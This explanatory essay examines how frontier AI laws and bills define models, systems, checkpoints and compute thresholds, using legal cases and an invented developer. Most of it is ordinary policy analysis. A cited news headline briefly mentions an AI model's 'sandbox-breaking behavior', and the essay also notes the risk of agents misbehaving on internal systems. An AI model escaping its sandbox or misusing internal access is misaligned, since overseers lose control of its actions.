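# Models, agents, checkpoints and products: how frontier AI rules define what they regulate

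## How one trained model becomes many things that people use

Frontier AI laws place special duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples include the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The EU law requires these companies, among other things, to evaluate their models for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Every such law has to define what it applies to, which is difficult because a developer may sell one trained model under several names, change it every few weeks and use it internally before releasing it to the public, while other companies alter it and build on it.

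A model consists of parameters and an architecture. The parameters are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture is the design that determines how those numbers turn an input into an output. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes this definition after a review of regulations, standards and academic papers. It defines a system as the model plus the parts around it, such as the interface that handles inputs and outputs. Laws do not always use the terms this way, and it is hard to say whether some components belong to the model or to the rest of the system.

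### From the training run to the product

The main work on a frontier model begins with pre-training, one very large run in which the model learns to predict text. Smaller experimental runs may come before it. During pre-training, the developer's software shows the model a passage, compares its guess about the next token (a word or part of a word) with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to make later guesses slightly better. After trillions of tokens, the model has a broad command of language, facts and code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other methods in modern AI harness the intelligence that pre-training produces. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act, likewise treat the large pre-training run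 as the foundation of a model's general capabilities.

Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the European Commission gives an approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is small by frontier standards.

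The developer saves the model's parameters at intervals during training. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint and can run as a model on its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with those models, calls these copies "snapshots" and reports evaluations of the final ones unless otherwise stated. Some developers publish the whole series. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies an open model whose developers released checkpoints from six stages of training, so anyone downloading the model has to choose among them.

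Post-training is all training after the large first run. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model trains further on a smaller set of chosen examples. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

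The effect can be large. A Chinese news report on Kaplan's data, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives figures for three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their pre-training loss, which measures how badly the raw model predicts text, was almost identical, but their scores on a general index of capability rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5. A regulator who examined only the pre-trained models would have seen little difference between them.

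Post-training also gives a model much of its caution. During training, Anthropic has a "helpful-only" version of the model without safeguards, and lets outside testers examine versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. So a developer may have two versions of a model at the same time and under the same name, only one of which refuses dangerous requests.

In distillation, a developer trains a second model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of the first. The new model has its own parameters and is cheaper to run, but behaves in many ways like the original. Outsiders can also distill a model without permission. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's complaints about "illicit distillation" of Claude. The European Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard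 to tell where one model ends, along with merging the parameters of several models and quantisation, which stores parameters less precisely to save memory.

People usually use a trained model as part of a system, in which the developer has added standing instructions (the system prompt), filters that block some requests, and settings such as how long the model may reason before it answers. These additions change the model's behaviour without changing its parameters. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its chat site, claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests.

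An agent needs one more layer, the scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop. In the loop, the model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or the scaffold stops it. The blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, which calls this layer the "harness" when it is part of a test, treats a benchmark score as depending on the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring method. Its author, a practitioner, guesses that small changes to each would reorder the top five on most benchmarks. The guess fits how these systems work, since a model without a tool for running code cannot test the program it writes.

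Products are the last stage, and their names don't reliably identify the underlying model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, according to Anthropic. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations. Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities, also runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every customer on the Claude Enterprise plan.

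One name can also cover several models. If the filters on the next version, Fable 5.2, block a request, an older model answers instead. Help Net Security identifies that model as Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. At the launch of the first Fable in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that, on average, under 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards.

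Researchers who need to know exactly what they are testing therefore do not rely on product names. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) identified each open model by a specific file revision and each commercial model by a dated snapshot. If a company retired a snapshot during the experiment, the researchers ran both the old and new snapshots and reported the results separately.

Much of a model's use happens where customers cannot see it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly working on their successors. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that the company's analysis covered more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on its internal platform.

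### The four jobs of a legal definition

A law on frontier AI needs to define what it regulates, who is responsible, when duties begin, and which later changes renew those duties.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a category of products without some way to tell which products are in the category. When the definition is unclear, cautious companies do more than the law requires, others break the law without meaning to, and the public pays for the lawsuits and gets less protection.

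People can disagree about how the law defines even simple objects. A US statute on energy efficiency covers "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy interpreted that to mean motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A trade association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small, and lost in 2011. Both sides could at least agree on which motor they were arguing about and how powerful it was. They might not agree on either for an AI model that exists in dozens of checkpoints and changes while people use it.

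It matters which company is held responsible, because training a model and turning it into a product often involves more than one. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese criminal case over AlienChat, a chat application that produced obscene material. The court convicted the application's developers and did not blame the underlying model's developer, because parts of the system around the model had drawn out the behaviour. Corporate structure also complicates the choice. The AI Act places its duties on the "provider", broadly the organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The provider of Claude models in Europe is Anthropic Ireland, Limited. Whoever is held responsible must be able to meet the legal requirements, and a business that merely licenses a model cannot, for instance, describe training data it has never seen.

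A legislature can choose when a developer's duties begin, from the planning of the training run to the first sale. Starting early covers dangers that arise inside the company, such as theft of the parameters or an agent that misbehaves on internal systems, but it also burdens projects that may never be released. A law can set different starting points for different duties. The European Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the AI Act's threshold for the most advanced class. By contrast, the Act requires technical documentation for models that the provider places on the market.

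A law also needs a test for which changes to a model renew the developer's duties. If every change did, a developer that updates its model weekly would have to produce new documents each week, and officials would have to read them. But if no change renewed them, one safety assessment could go on covering a model that had since gained new abilities. Developers' own terms do not settle which changes should count, because a company might choose "new model" or "upgrade" for marketing reasons. Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 as configurations of a new model. Ten weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented their successors as upgrades.

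### Wide and narrow definitions, rules and standards

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers things that lawmakers had no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it misses things they meant to regulate. The same definition can fail both ways. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many operations per second it could theoretically perform. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that ordinary commercial computers soon became fast enough to qualify, and the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. The measure later became outdated, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

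How much harm each error does depends on the duty. If the law requires a short notification, including a few harmless models does little damage, so it makes sense to define the category widely. Under a licence requirement or a ban, however, every harmless model inside the definition may mean a delayed or abandoned product.

Drafters can write the test as a bright-line rule or a flexible standard. A bright-line rule depends on a fact that takes little judgement to establish, most often the amount of training compute. A standard describes what the legislature cares about and leaves someone to judge what fits the description. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, contained both a placeholder compute figure and a broad definition covering models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security".

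The main argument for a bright line is certainty. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. Officials can check the number, and two companies in the same position get the same answer. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Developers can learn to build more capable models below the line, either to avoid the law or because methods improve, and the line then protects less each year. An agency can move the line, but amending a regulation in the United States ordinarily takes several months to several years.

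A standard stays closer to the law's purpose and goes out of date more slowly, but it is harder to apply. Tests of dangerous ability can be disputed, a company may not know in advance what an official will decide, and generally nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists. Duties that begin before or during training therefore seem to need some measurable input, however crude. For duties that begin at release, the choice is more open because there is already a model to test.

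Rules often combine a numerical threshold with judgement. The European Commission treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. But a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the category even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it, and a model below the threshold can fall inside if it is unusually versatile. These exceptions correct the threshold's worst errors, but they require judgement in the cases where a company and the Commission are most likely to disagree.

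### An invented case

One invented developer can show how these choices play out. The facts are as follows.

- Developer A pre-trains a model, M, with 7 × 10^25 FLOP. It then adds 4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26.
- A uses M internally for two months before anyone outside the company has access.
- A then sells M to the public as a chat app and as a coding agent.
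- A gives vetted partners a version with fewer safeguards. The parameters are the same as in the public version, but A has switched off some of the filters.
- A distils a small model from M.
- A updates M every week, training it a little further and replacing the version that customers use. The product names stay the same.
- Company B, an unrelated business, fine-tunes M with 5 × 10^21 FLOP for its own customers.

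The numbers are realistic. By the Commission's approximation, A's pre-training compute would be enough to train a dense model with 500 billion parameters on about 23 trillion tokens of text. M is on the large side for 2026, since IT之家 reports Kaplan as saying that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP. Reinforcement learning makes up 36% of M's total compute and brings it above 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the 2023 executive order. B's contribution is only about 1/22,000 of M's total, but it would be enough to train a 500-billion-parameter model on some 1.7 billion tokens of B's own data.

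The case raises these questions:

- Does the law regulate M's parameters alone, or also the prompts, filters and tools that A has put around them?
- Is M a frontier model, and would it be one if the reinforcement learning did not count? Is the small distilled model one as well?
- After a year of weekly updates, does A have one model, fifty-two, or some number in between?
- Does B answer for M as a whole, for its own changes, or for nothing?
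- Does the coding agent have a legal status of its own, separate from the model inside it?
- Did A's duties begin with pre-training, with the first day of internal use, with the partners' access or with the first public sale?
- Can one safety assessment cover the chat app, the coding agent and the partners' version?
- Which of these questions would still matter if the law attached its duties to A as a company, whatever models it happened to have?

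## What counts as an AI model and what belongs to the system around it

The EU AI Act places one set of duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and another on providers of general-purpose AI models. It defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model", even though the second definition depends on that term. Sun and colleagues argue that this gap makes it unclear when a company that alters someone else's model takes on a provider's duties.

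The EU AI Act comes closest to defining an AI model in recital 97. Recitals form the preamble of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own. According to recital 97, models are essential components of AI systems, but "they do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, "such as for example a user interface". A chat app is therefore a system that contains a model. The recital does not specify whether the app's system prompt, content filters and document search are also part of the model.

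Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues compared the Commission, Parliament and Council drafts of the Act before the final political agreement, and discussed how "AI system" and "AI model" differ in meaning.

The Act's definition of an AI system does not help to separate the model from the system around it. Villalobos-Quesada examines the definition's seven elements in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* and finds that most of them exclude very little. A system must be "machine-based", for example, but the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) extend that to quantum computers and even to biological systems that can compute. Adaptiveness is optional, and objectives may be explicit or implicit. The element that most distinguishes AI from ordinary software is inference, meaning that the system works out from its input how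 to produce an output, but a model does that too. Read literally, the definition could describe a bare model running on a server. Only recital 97 distinguishes the two, and it gives a single example of a component that a model lacks.

### How the word "model" changed its meaning

Sun and colleagues trace the confusion to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which describes an agent that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. The "agent function" is the abstract rule that maps everything the agent has perceived to an action, and the "agent program" is the software that carries out that rule on a physical machine. The "model" is only the agent's knowledge of how the world works, which lets it predict what it cannot observe, such as food going off in a closed fridge. Another part of the agent decides what to do, and some agents have no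 model.

In 2019 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adapted this scheme for policymakers. It described an AI system as having sensors, actuators and an "operational logic" that turns the sensors' data into outputs. The operational logic was almost the same as the textbook's agent function, and a model was still a representation of the system's environment. The OECD also allowed sensors and actuators to be human, so a credit-scoring program and the bank employee who acts on its score could together be one AI system.

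In 2022 the OECD simplified its diagram and replaced the label "operational logic" with "AI model", so the diagram now showed the model receiving the system's input and producing its output. The accompanying text still defined a model as a representation of the environment, but added that models interact with that environment. Sun and colleagues consider this last claim a mistake. In a program that plays a video game, for example, the model produces a probability for each possible move, and the software around it makes the move.

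Sun and colleagues count five descriptions of a model in the OECD's explanatory memorandum as of 2024: a component that makes inferences, a representation, an input-output function, a predictor of the environment, and a policy (the rule an agent trained with reinforcement learning uses to pick its actions). Researchers call a method "model-free" when the agent learns a policy without learning to predict its environment, but under the OECD's wording such an agent still contains a model, because its policy counts as one.

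The OECD was partly adopting the way engineers already used the word "model". Language models got their name because they model language, and after pre-training, GPT-3 was a model of the text it had learned from. Fine-tuning made it a better assistant but a worse model of that text, since it produced less of the offensive language found there. People still called it a model, because the word had come to mean the part of a system that does the reasoning.

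The OECD acknowledges that people interpret "model" differently, and it deliberately left questions of liability out of its definition of an AI system. Loose usage does little harm in a discussion document, but legislators and standards bodies borrowed the OECD's language. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology credits the OECD for its definition of an AI system, and the final EU AI Act closely follows the OECD's revised wording, which the OECD drafted with the EU's negotiations in mind. The Act makes legal duties depend on the distinction between a model and a system, which the OECD had never needed to make precise.

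The evidence for this history comes from two searches by Sun and colleagues. They searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 that used words such as "definition" or "taxonomy" within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym, screened 896 papers and included 37. They also searched more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand. The two searches produced 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, and 43 of models. These counts are rough because some definitions appear in both searches, others are copies of earlier ones, and the database search covered only English. The evidence that one definition derives from another is stronger where a document credits its source than where the wording is merely similar.

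### A test for each component

Sun and colleagues base their own definitions on the 2024 memorandum's description of a model as a core component. They define a system as the model's parameters and architecture plus an interface and the configuration that connects everything, and say it may contain more than one model.

Sun and colleagues first drew three criteria from the memorandum for deciding which parts of a system belong to the model. Such a part should be a core component that the system needs for inference, and its parameters should change during training and usually stay fixed after deployment. They then reduced these criteria to two questions, whether the part is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters. The shorter test also works for a model that keeps learning while people use it. The table applies this test to a system built on a large language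 model.

| Part | What it is | Component of the system? | Trained parameters? | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training adjusts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activations | Intermediate results computed for one input | No | No | No |
| User's prompt | What the user types | No | No | No |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions | Yes, if stored in the configuration | No | No |
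| Retrieval database | Documents that the system searches to help it answer | Yes, if built in | No | No |
| Temperature | A setting for how much chance affects the choice of each token | No, a setting | No | No |
| Rule-based filter | Software that blocks listed words, for example | Yes | No | No |
| Trained filter | A classifier that has learned to spot harmful text | Yes | Yes | In some cases |
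| LoRA adapter | A small set of trained parameters attached to a frozen model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixture-of-experts | Several sub-networks and a router that picks a few for each token | Yes | Yes | Yes, all as one model |

Sun and colleagues count architecture as part of the model because parameters are useless without instructions for applying them, even though nobody trains architecture and it would fail the second question. They use "architecture" narrowly to mean the exact sequence of operations and connections in a particular model, not a general family such as "transformer".

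Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, shows why an adapter belongs to the model. A language model stores its weights in large matrices. Suppose one of them, W, has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices, U with 10,000 rows and 8 columns and V with 8 rows and 10,000 columns. The model then computes with

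W′ = W + UV

U and V together contain 160,000 numbers, 0.16% as many as W. A developer can keep them in a separate file or permanently add their product to W. The outputs are the same either way, apart from rounding, so it would be strange if this choice decided whether the developer had changed the model.

Sun and colleagues also count several trained parts as one model when the parts work together to produce a single inference and cannot produce it separately. An adapter meets this condition, as do the experts and router in a mixture-of-experts model.

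The test depends on where a behaviour is stored, regardless of how important it is. Suppose developer A has trained model M. If A writes "refuse questions about making pathogens" into the system prompt, M stays the same, but training the refusal into an adapter changes M, even though users might not notice a difference. This matters in practice because a thief who copies M's parameters gets the trained refusal but not the system prompt. Anyone assessing what the stolen model could do would need to know which safeguards were in the parameters.

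### Where the test strains

Trained filters are the hardest case. A developer may put a classifier in front of the main model to catch dangerous requests. The classifier is a component and consists of trained parameters, so it meets both tests. Sun and colleagues' table lists such filters as part of the model "in some cases", but elsewhere in the study they class filters and guardrails as parts of the system.

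Their rule for combining parts suggests a better answer. A classifier that reads a request and estimates the chance that it is harmful can do so without the main model, so it is a second model within the system. But some classifiers read the main model's activations instead of the request, and the rule does not seem to settle whether these are separate models. They cannot work without the main model, which suggests that the classifier and the main model are one model, but the main model can answer questions without the classifier, which suggests that they are two.

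This could affect the version A offers vetted partners, which has some filters switched off. If those filters are separate from M, the partners have the same model as the public. If any of them is part of M, the partners have a different model, and A may need to document it separately.

Under the EU's AI Act, the line between model and system matters less for the largest developers. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the EU's code of practice for complying lists input and output filters and staged access among the suitable measures. A provider can therefore meet a duty about its model by adding parts to the system. Sun and colleagues add that packaging should not change a company's status, so a company that sells a model, its filters and its prompt together as a "model" is still a model provider. They also support a proposal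 that providers state in their documentation where their model ends. That would give officials a stated boundary to check, but a company could draw it to put a component on whichever side carries fewer duties.

Sun and colleagues leave open whether a developer creates a new model by changing only part of the architecture, the activation functions, and leaving the weights alone. An activation function is a fixed formula that the model applies to intermediate results, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Under their definition, the exact computation is part of the model, so changing the formula at least changes the model. An official who identified models by comparing their weight files would miss the change.

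A more likely example is a mixture-of-experts model whose operator raises the number of experts consulted for each token from two to four. Like temperature, this number is not a trained parameter, may be stored in a settings file, and can be changed by the operator at any time. But it alters the computation that scores the possible next tokens, while temperature only affects the choice among tokens after the model has scored them. Under the definition's wording, the number of experts therefore seems to belong to the model and temperature to the system. A non-specialist would struggle to see this difference from the settings file, although Sun and colleagues want legal definitions that non-specialists can apply.

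It is also unclear where the system ends. A database that a company maintains for its chatbot is fairly clearly a component of the system. A live web search is harder to classify, since the whole web cannot be part of the chatbot. Sun and colleagues leave this open, as they do whether an agent's tools are part of the system, though they have no doubt that agents are systems.

They count training data as part of the model, because it shaped the parameters, and data looked up during use as part of the system. This division works better as a guide to whether a complaint about data concerns the model or the system than as a description of what a model is made of, since a model is not a copy of its training set.

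### Other ways to draw the line

Where Sun and colleagues propose two parts, Tomić and Štimac (2025) propose three in *Pinning Down an Octopus*: the decision model, the data and the interface. They looked for features that stay the same as AI products change, just as an octopus keeps its three hearts and eight limbs when it changes colour and shape. Within the three parts, they identify nine issues that deserve regulators' attention. Because data is a separate part, nobody has to decide whether training data belongs to the model. The scheme is meant to show regulators where problems arise, and it is less useful for deciding which company must fix them. It also has no part into which a system prompt fits neatly.

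*What are AI systems?* (Meinel, Baum and colleagues, 2026) examines the boundary between AI and ordinary software, and finds the Act's inference criterion too vague for real cases. One of its examples is COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Technically simple software like this can have serious consequences. If the Act leaves out rule-based systems, a company could use machine learning to work out a set of rules, sell only the rules and escape regulation. The paper suggests "limited controllability" as a more workable sign that something is an AI system. This may separate AI from ordinary software better than inference does, but it would not show where the model ends and the rest of the system begins, because how far people can control a system depends on all its parts.

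Sun and colleagues argue that separating models from systems is useful because different companies often handle different stages and can prevent different harms. The important question for a regulator is whether a component is a separate unit under a distinct company's control. Companies may divide the work by contract, as long as some identifiable party bears each duty. If technology changes so that the boundary no longer matches differences in control, lawmakers should revise or abandon it.

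In the invented case, a rule based on control would make company A responsible for M's training data and company B responsible for the system prompt of its product built on M. A rule based on the model's boundary would mostly do the same, since pre-training concerns the model and the prompt belongs to the system. The two rules assign responsibility differently when B fine-tunes M, because B then changes parameters that A may still hold on its own servers.

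Control has drawbacks as a legal test. It depends on the details of each business relationship, which may be in a confidential contract. A powerful developer could also use that contract to push duties onto a small customer. An engineer can check whether something consists of trained parameters without reading any contract. It therefore seems sensible to use the technical definition to describe the parts and control to decide who is responsible for them.

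### Three disputes

Sun and colleagues apply their definitions to three real disputes, and the boundary turns out to matter in a different way in each.

A Shanghai court, the Xuhui District People's Court, found AlienChat's two developers guilty in September 2025 of making obscene material for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model and sold subscriptions. They argued that any large language model can produce sexual content, so the app had only exposed an existing ability. The court focused instead on how they had modified the system prompt, configured the safety constraints and designed the interaction, which in its view deliberately drew out explicit conversations and kept them going. The developers had appealed by January 2026.

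Here the boundary between model and system helped to explain where the behaviour came from. The model's ability was necessary for the offence, but the additions were why explicit content appeared routinely and at scale. The court reached that conclusion from evidence of what the developers had done and intended, without needing a definition of "AI model". It would have had much the same evidence if they had produced the effect by fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues accept that clearer definitions would mainly have helped to organise the argument.

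In March 2023, the Italian data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT in Italy after finding that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting and processing the personal data used in training. ChatGPT returned the following month, after OpenAI added information for users and ways for them to exercise their rights. The authority later fined the company €15 million. The order raised a question about remedies because OpenAI did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated the personal data used in earlier training.

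The order thus stopped a system because of a complaint that was partly about a model. New notices on a website do not remove anything from the model's parameters. OpenAI was responsible either way, because it had trained the model and also ran the service. If one company had trained GPT-3.5 and another had run ChatGPT, an order against the service would have applied to a business that could not correct the training. Even a perfect definition of where the model ends and the system begins would not give the authority a good way to remove one person's data from a trained model.

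Clearview AI sells facial recognition. It collected photographs from public websites and converted each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so customers could upload a picture and find matches. By 2024 its database covered more than 50 billion images. Clearview argued that its algorithm was a neutral tool, separate from the data.

The 2022 settlement of a US lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union followed that division. It barred Clearview from giving most private entities access to the database, with a wider five-year bar in Illinois, but let the company sell the algorithm without the database elsewhere in the country. Clearview admitted no liability. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia instead treated the embeddings as biometric data about identifiable people, and Clearview could not continue operating there.

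In Sun and colleagues' terms, the settlement restricted part of the system but not the model, so the boundary between them shaped the American remedy. The difference between countries came mainly from their privacy laws, not from this boundary, which also cannot determine whether an embedding is biometric data. The algorithm was not entirely separate from the photographs, since Clearview had trained it on images collected in the same way. Under Sun and colleagues' rule, a complaint about those training images would concern the model, which the settlement did not restrict.

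### American definitions of a "model"

The problem also appears in a U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would create federal rules for frontier models. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July, and it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

The bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a foundation model as an "artificial intelligence model" with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. It takes the meaning of "artificial intelligence model" from a 2020 statute, at 15 U.S.C. 9401.

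That section, as printed in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), defines eleven terms, but "artificial intelligence model" is not one of them. It does define "artificial intelligence", as a kind of "machine-based system". The definition mentions models only in describing how AI systems abstract what they perceive "into models" and use those models to formulate options. This is the OECD's language from 2019, in which a model was a representation of the system's surroundings.

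If the bill passed unchanged, a court would have to decide what "artificial intelligence model" means. It could treat the term as another name for "artificial intelligence", which would make a model an entire machine-based system. Or it could look at the rest of the bill, where the evidence is mixed. The bill defines a model weight as a number "in a frontier model" that training adjusts, and refers to harm that a model causes "in combination with other software". Both phrases suggest something narrower than a whole system. But "adding a new feature" can count as a substantial modification of a model, which suggests something more like a product.

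The gap would probably not change which companies the bill covers, because the compute threshold applies to something a developer has trained. But the gap could change what those companies have to assess. Another House bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), would add a definition of "artificial intelligence system" to the same section of the Code but would not define "model".

California did define an AI model, but as a kind of system. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which enacted the state's frontier AI law, describes an "artificial intelligence model" in nearly the same words that the OECD and the EU use for an AI system. SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, also defined a model as a "machine-based system", according to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

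President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined an AI model as a component, and an AI system as any software, hardware or tool that uses AI. The table compares these texts, with the OECD's wording taken from Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*.

| Text | Term defined | How the definition begins |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation, 2019 | AI system | "a machine-based system that can, for a given set of human-defined objectives" |
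| U.S. Code, 15 U.S.C. 9401 | Artificial intelligence | The same words |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | AI system | "a machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| California Legislature, SB 53 | Artificial intelligence model | "an engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy" |
| Executive order, 2023 (revoked) | AI model | "a component of an information system that implements AI technology" |

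California's wide definition does no harm where the law uses a more exact term. For example, one kind of safety incident that developers must report involves unauthorised access to "model weights", which the law defines separately as numbers adjusted through training. The wide definition matters more for the duty to publish a report when deploying a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. A developer that removes a filter may well have modified the model if a model is a machine-based system, but not if it is only parameters and architecture. Sun and colleagues recommend that lawmakers who want to reach beyond the model say so explicitly instead of widening the technical term "model".

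The 2023 order had a provision of this kind. Its definition of models that could pose serious security risks covered a model even if users received it with safeguards meant to block the dangerous abilities, so nobody had to decide whether those safeguards were part of the model. Under such a rule, A's public version of M and its version for vetted partners would have the same status.

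## Which models count as frontier models

After defining what a model is, a law must specify which few models are subject to extra duties. It can set a threshold of training compute, describe the capabilities that qualify a model, or let an official decide. The table shows which of these methods the main laws, orders and bills use.

| Law, order or bill | What it singles out | Test |
|---|---|---|
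| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI models | Able to do a wide range of tasks; the Commission treats more than 10^23 FLOP as a sign of this |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI models with systemic risk | "High-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission under Annex XIII |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Frontier models | More than 10^26 operations |
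| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Frontier models | More than 10^26 operations |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Models that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates | A classified test |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Superintelligent AI and its precursors | A list of traits |

The European and American thresholds differ in legal effect as well as in size. Under the EU AI Act, a model below 10^25 FLOP can still belong to the most advanced class, and the provider of a model above that threshold can try to persuade the Commission that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Under the American laws, a foundation model is a frontier model if and only if it is above 10^26 FLOP, regardless of how capable it is.

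American lawmakers set the threshold of 10^26 FLOP before any model had reached it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the most capable models of 2024 were trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less, so a model above the threshold would have been unprecedented. Lawmakers meant the threshold to be just above the compute used for existing models.

### Counting the operations

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, counts the computing power used in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" by the developer. California's law uses almost the same words. The count is therefore cumulative, so a developer cannot restart it by calling later training a new project.

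Recital 111 of the EU AI Act covers all computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is material that one model produces to train another. Under the annex to the Commission's guidelines, a developer counts the compute it uses to generate synthetic data for the model but leaves out failed experimental runs, because they add nothing to the finished model's parameters. If it merges several models into one, it adds up the compute behind each of them.

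Leaving out failed runs makes training compute easier to calculate, but developers also learn from failed experiments, and those lessons can greatly reduce the compute needed for the final run. Two companies could use the same total compute to train equally capable models, one with a single huge run and the other with a hundred small experiments followed by a modest run. Only the first company's model might exceed the threshold.

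Synthetic data can matter more than the training itself. In the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, about two of the six operations go into the model's guess and four into adjusting the parameters. Generating text needs only the guess, so it takes about 2 × P × D. Suppose that company A, in the invented case, has M write a trillion tokens and uses them to train a small model with 20 billion parameters. If M has 500 billion parameters, the two steps take:

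- generating the text: 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP
- training the small model: 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Under the EU's rule, the small model's total is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, nine times the compute used in its own training. The American texts do not mention synthetic data, and a developer could reasonably read them as counting only the 1.2 × 10^23. Neither total includes the compute that trained M, so a distilled model can have much of M's ability and stay far below the threshold. Including that compute would make every model distilled from M a frontier model, even one small enough to run on a phone.

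### One training run on both sides of the line

M crosses the EU's 10^25 threshold after about 3.3 trillion of its 23 trillion pre-training tokens, and crosses 10^26 three-quarters of the way through its reinforcement learning.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M after pre-training | 7 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| M after 2.9 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | 9.9 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
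| M when finished | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Small model distilled from M | about 1.1 × 10^24 | No | No |

The checkpoint at 9.9 × 10^25 training operations would probably behave much like the one at 1.01 × 10^26, but only the later one is a frontier model in California. A developer could stop training at the earlier checkpoint, sell it and have no frontier model.

The model might not stay below the threshold for long, though. If each weekly update added 10^23 FLOP, the total would pass 10^26 in the eleventh week. It would then become a frontier model through a routine update that its users might not notice.

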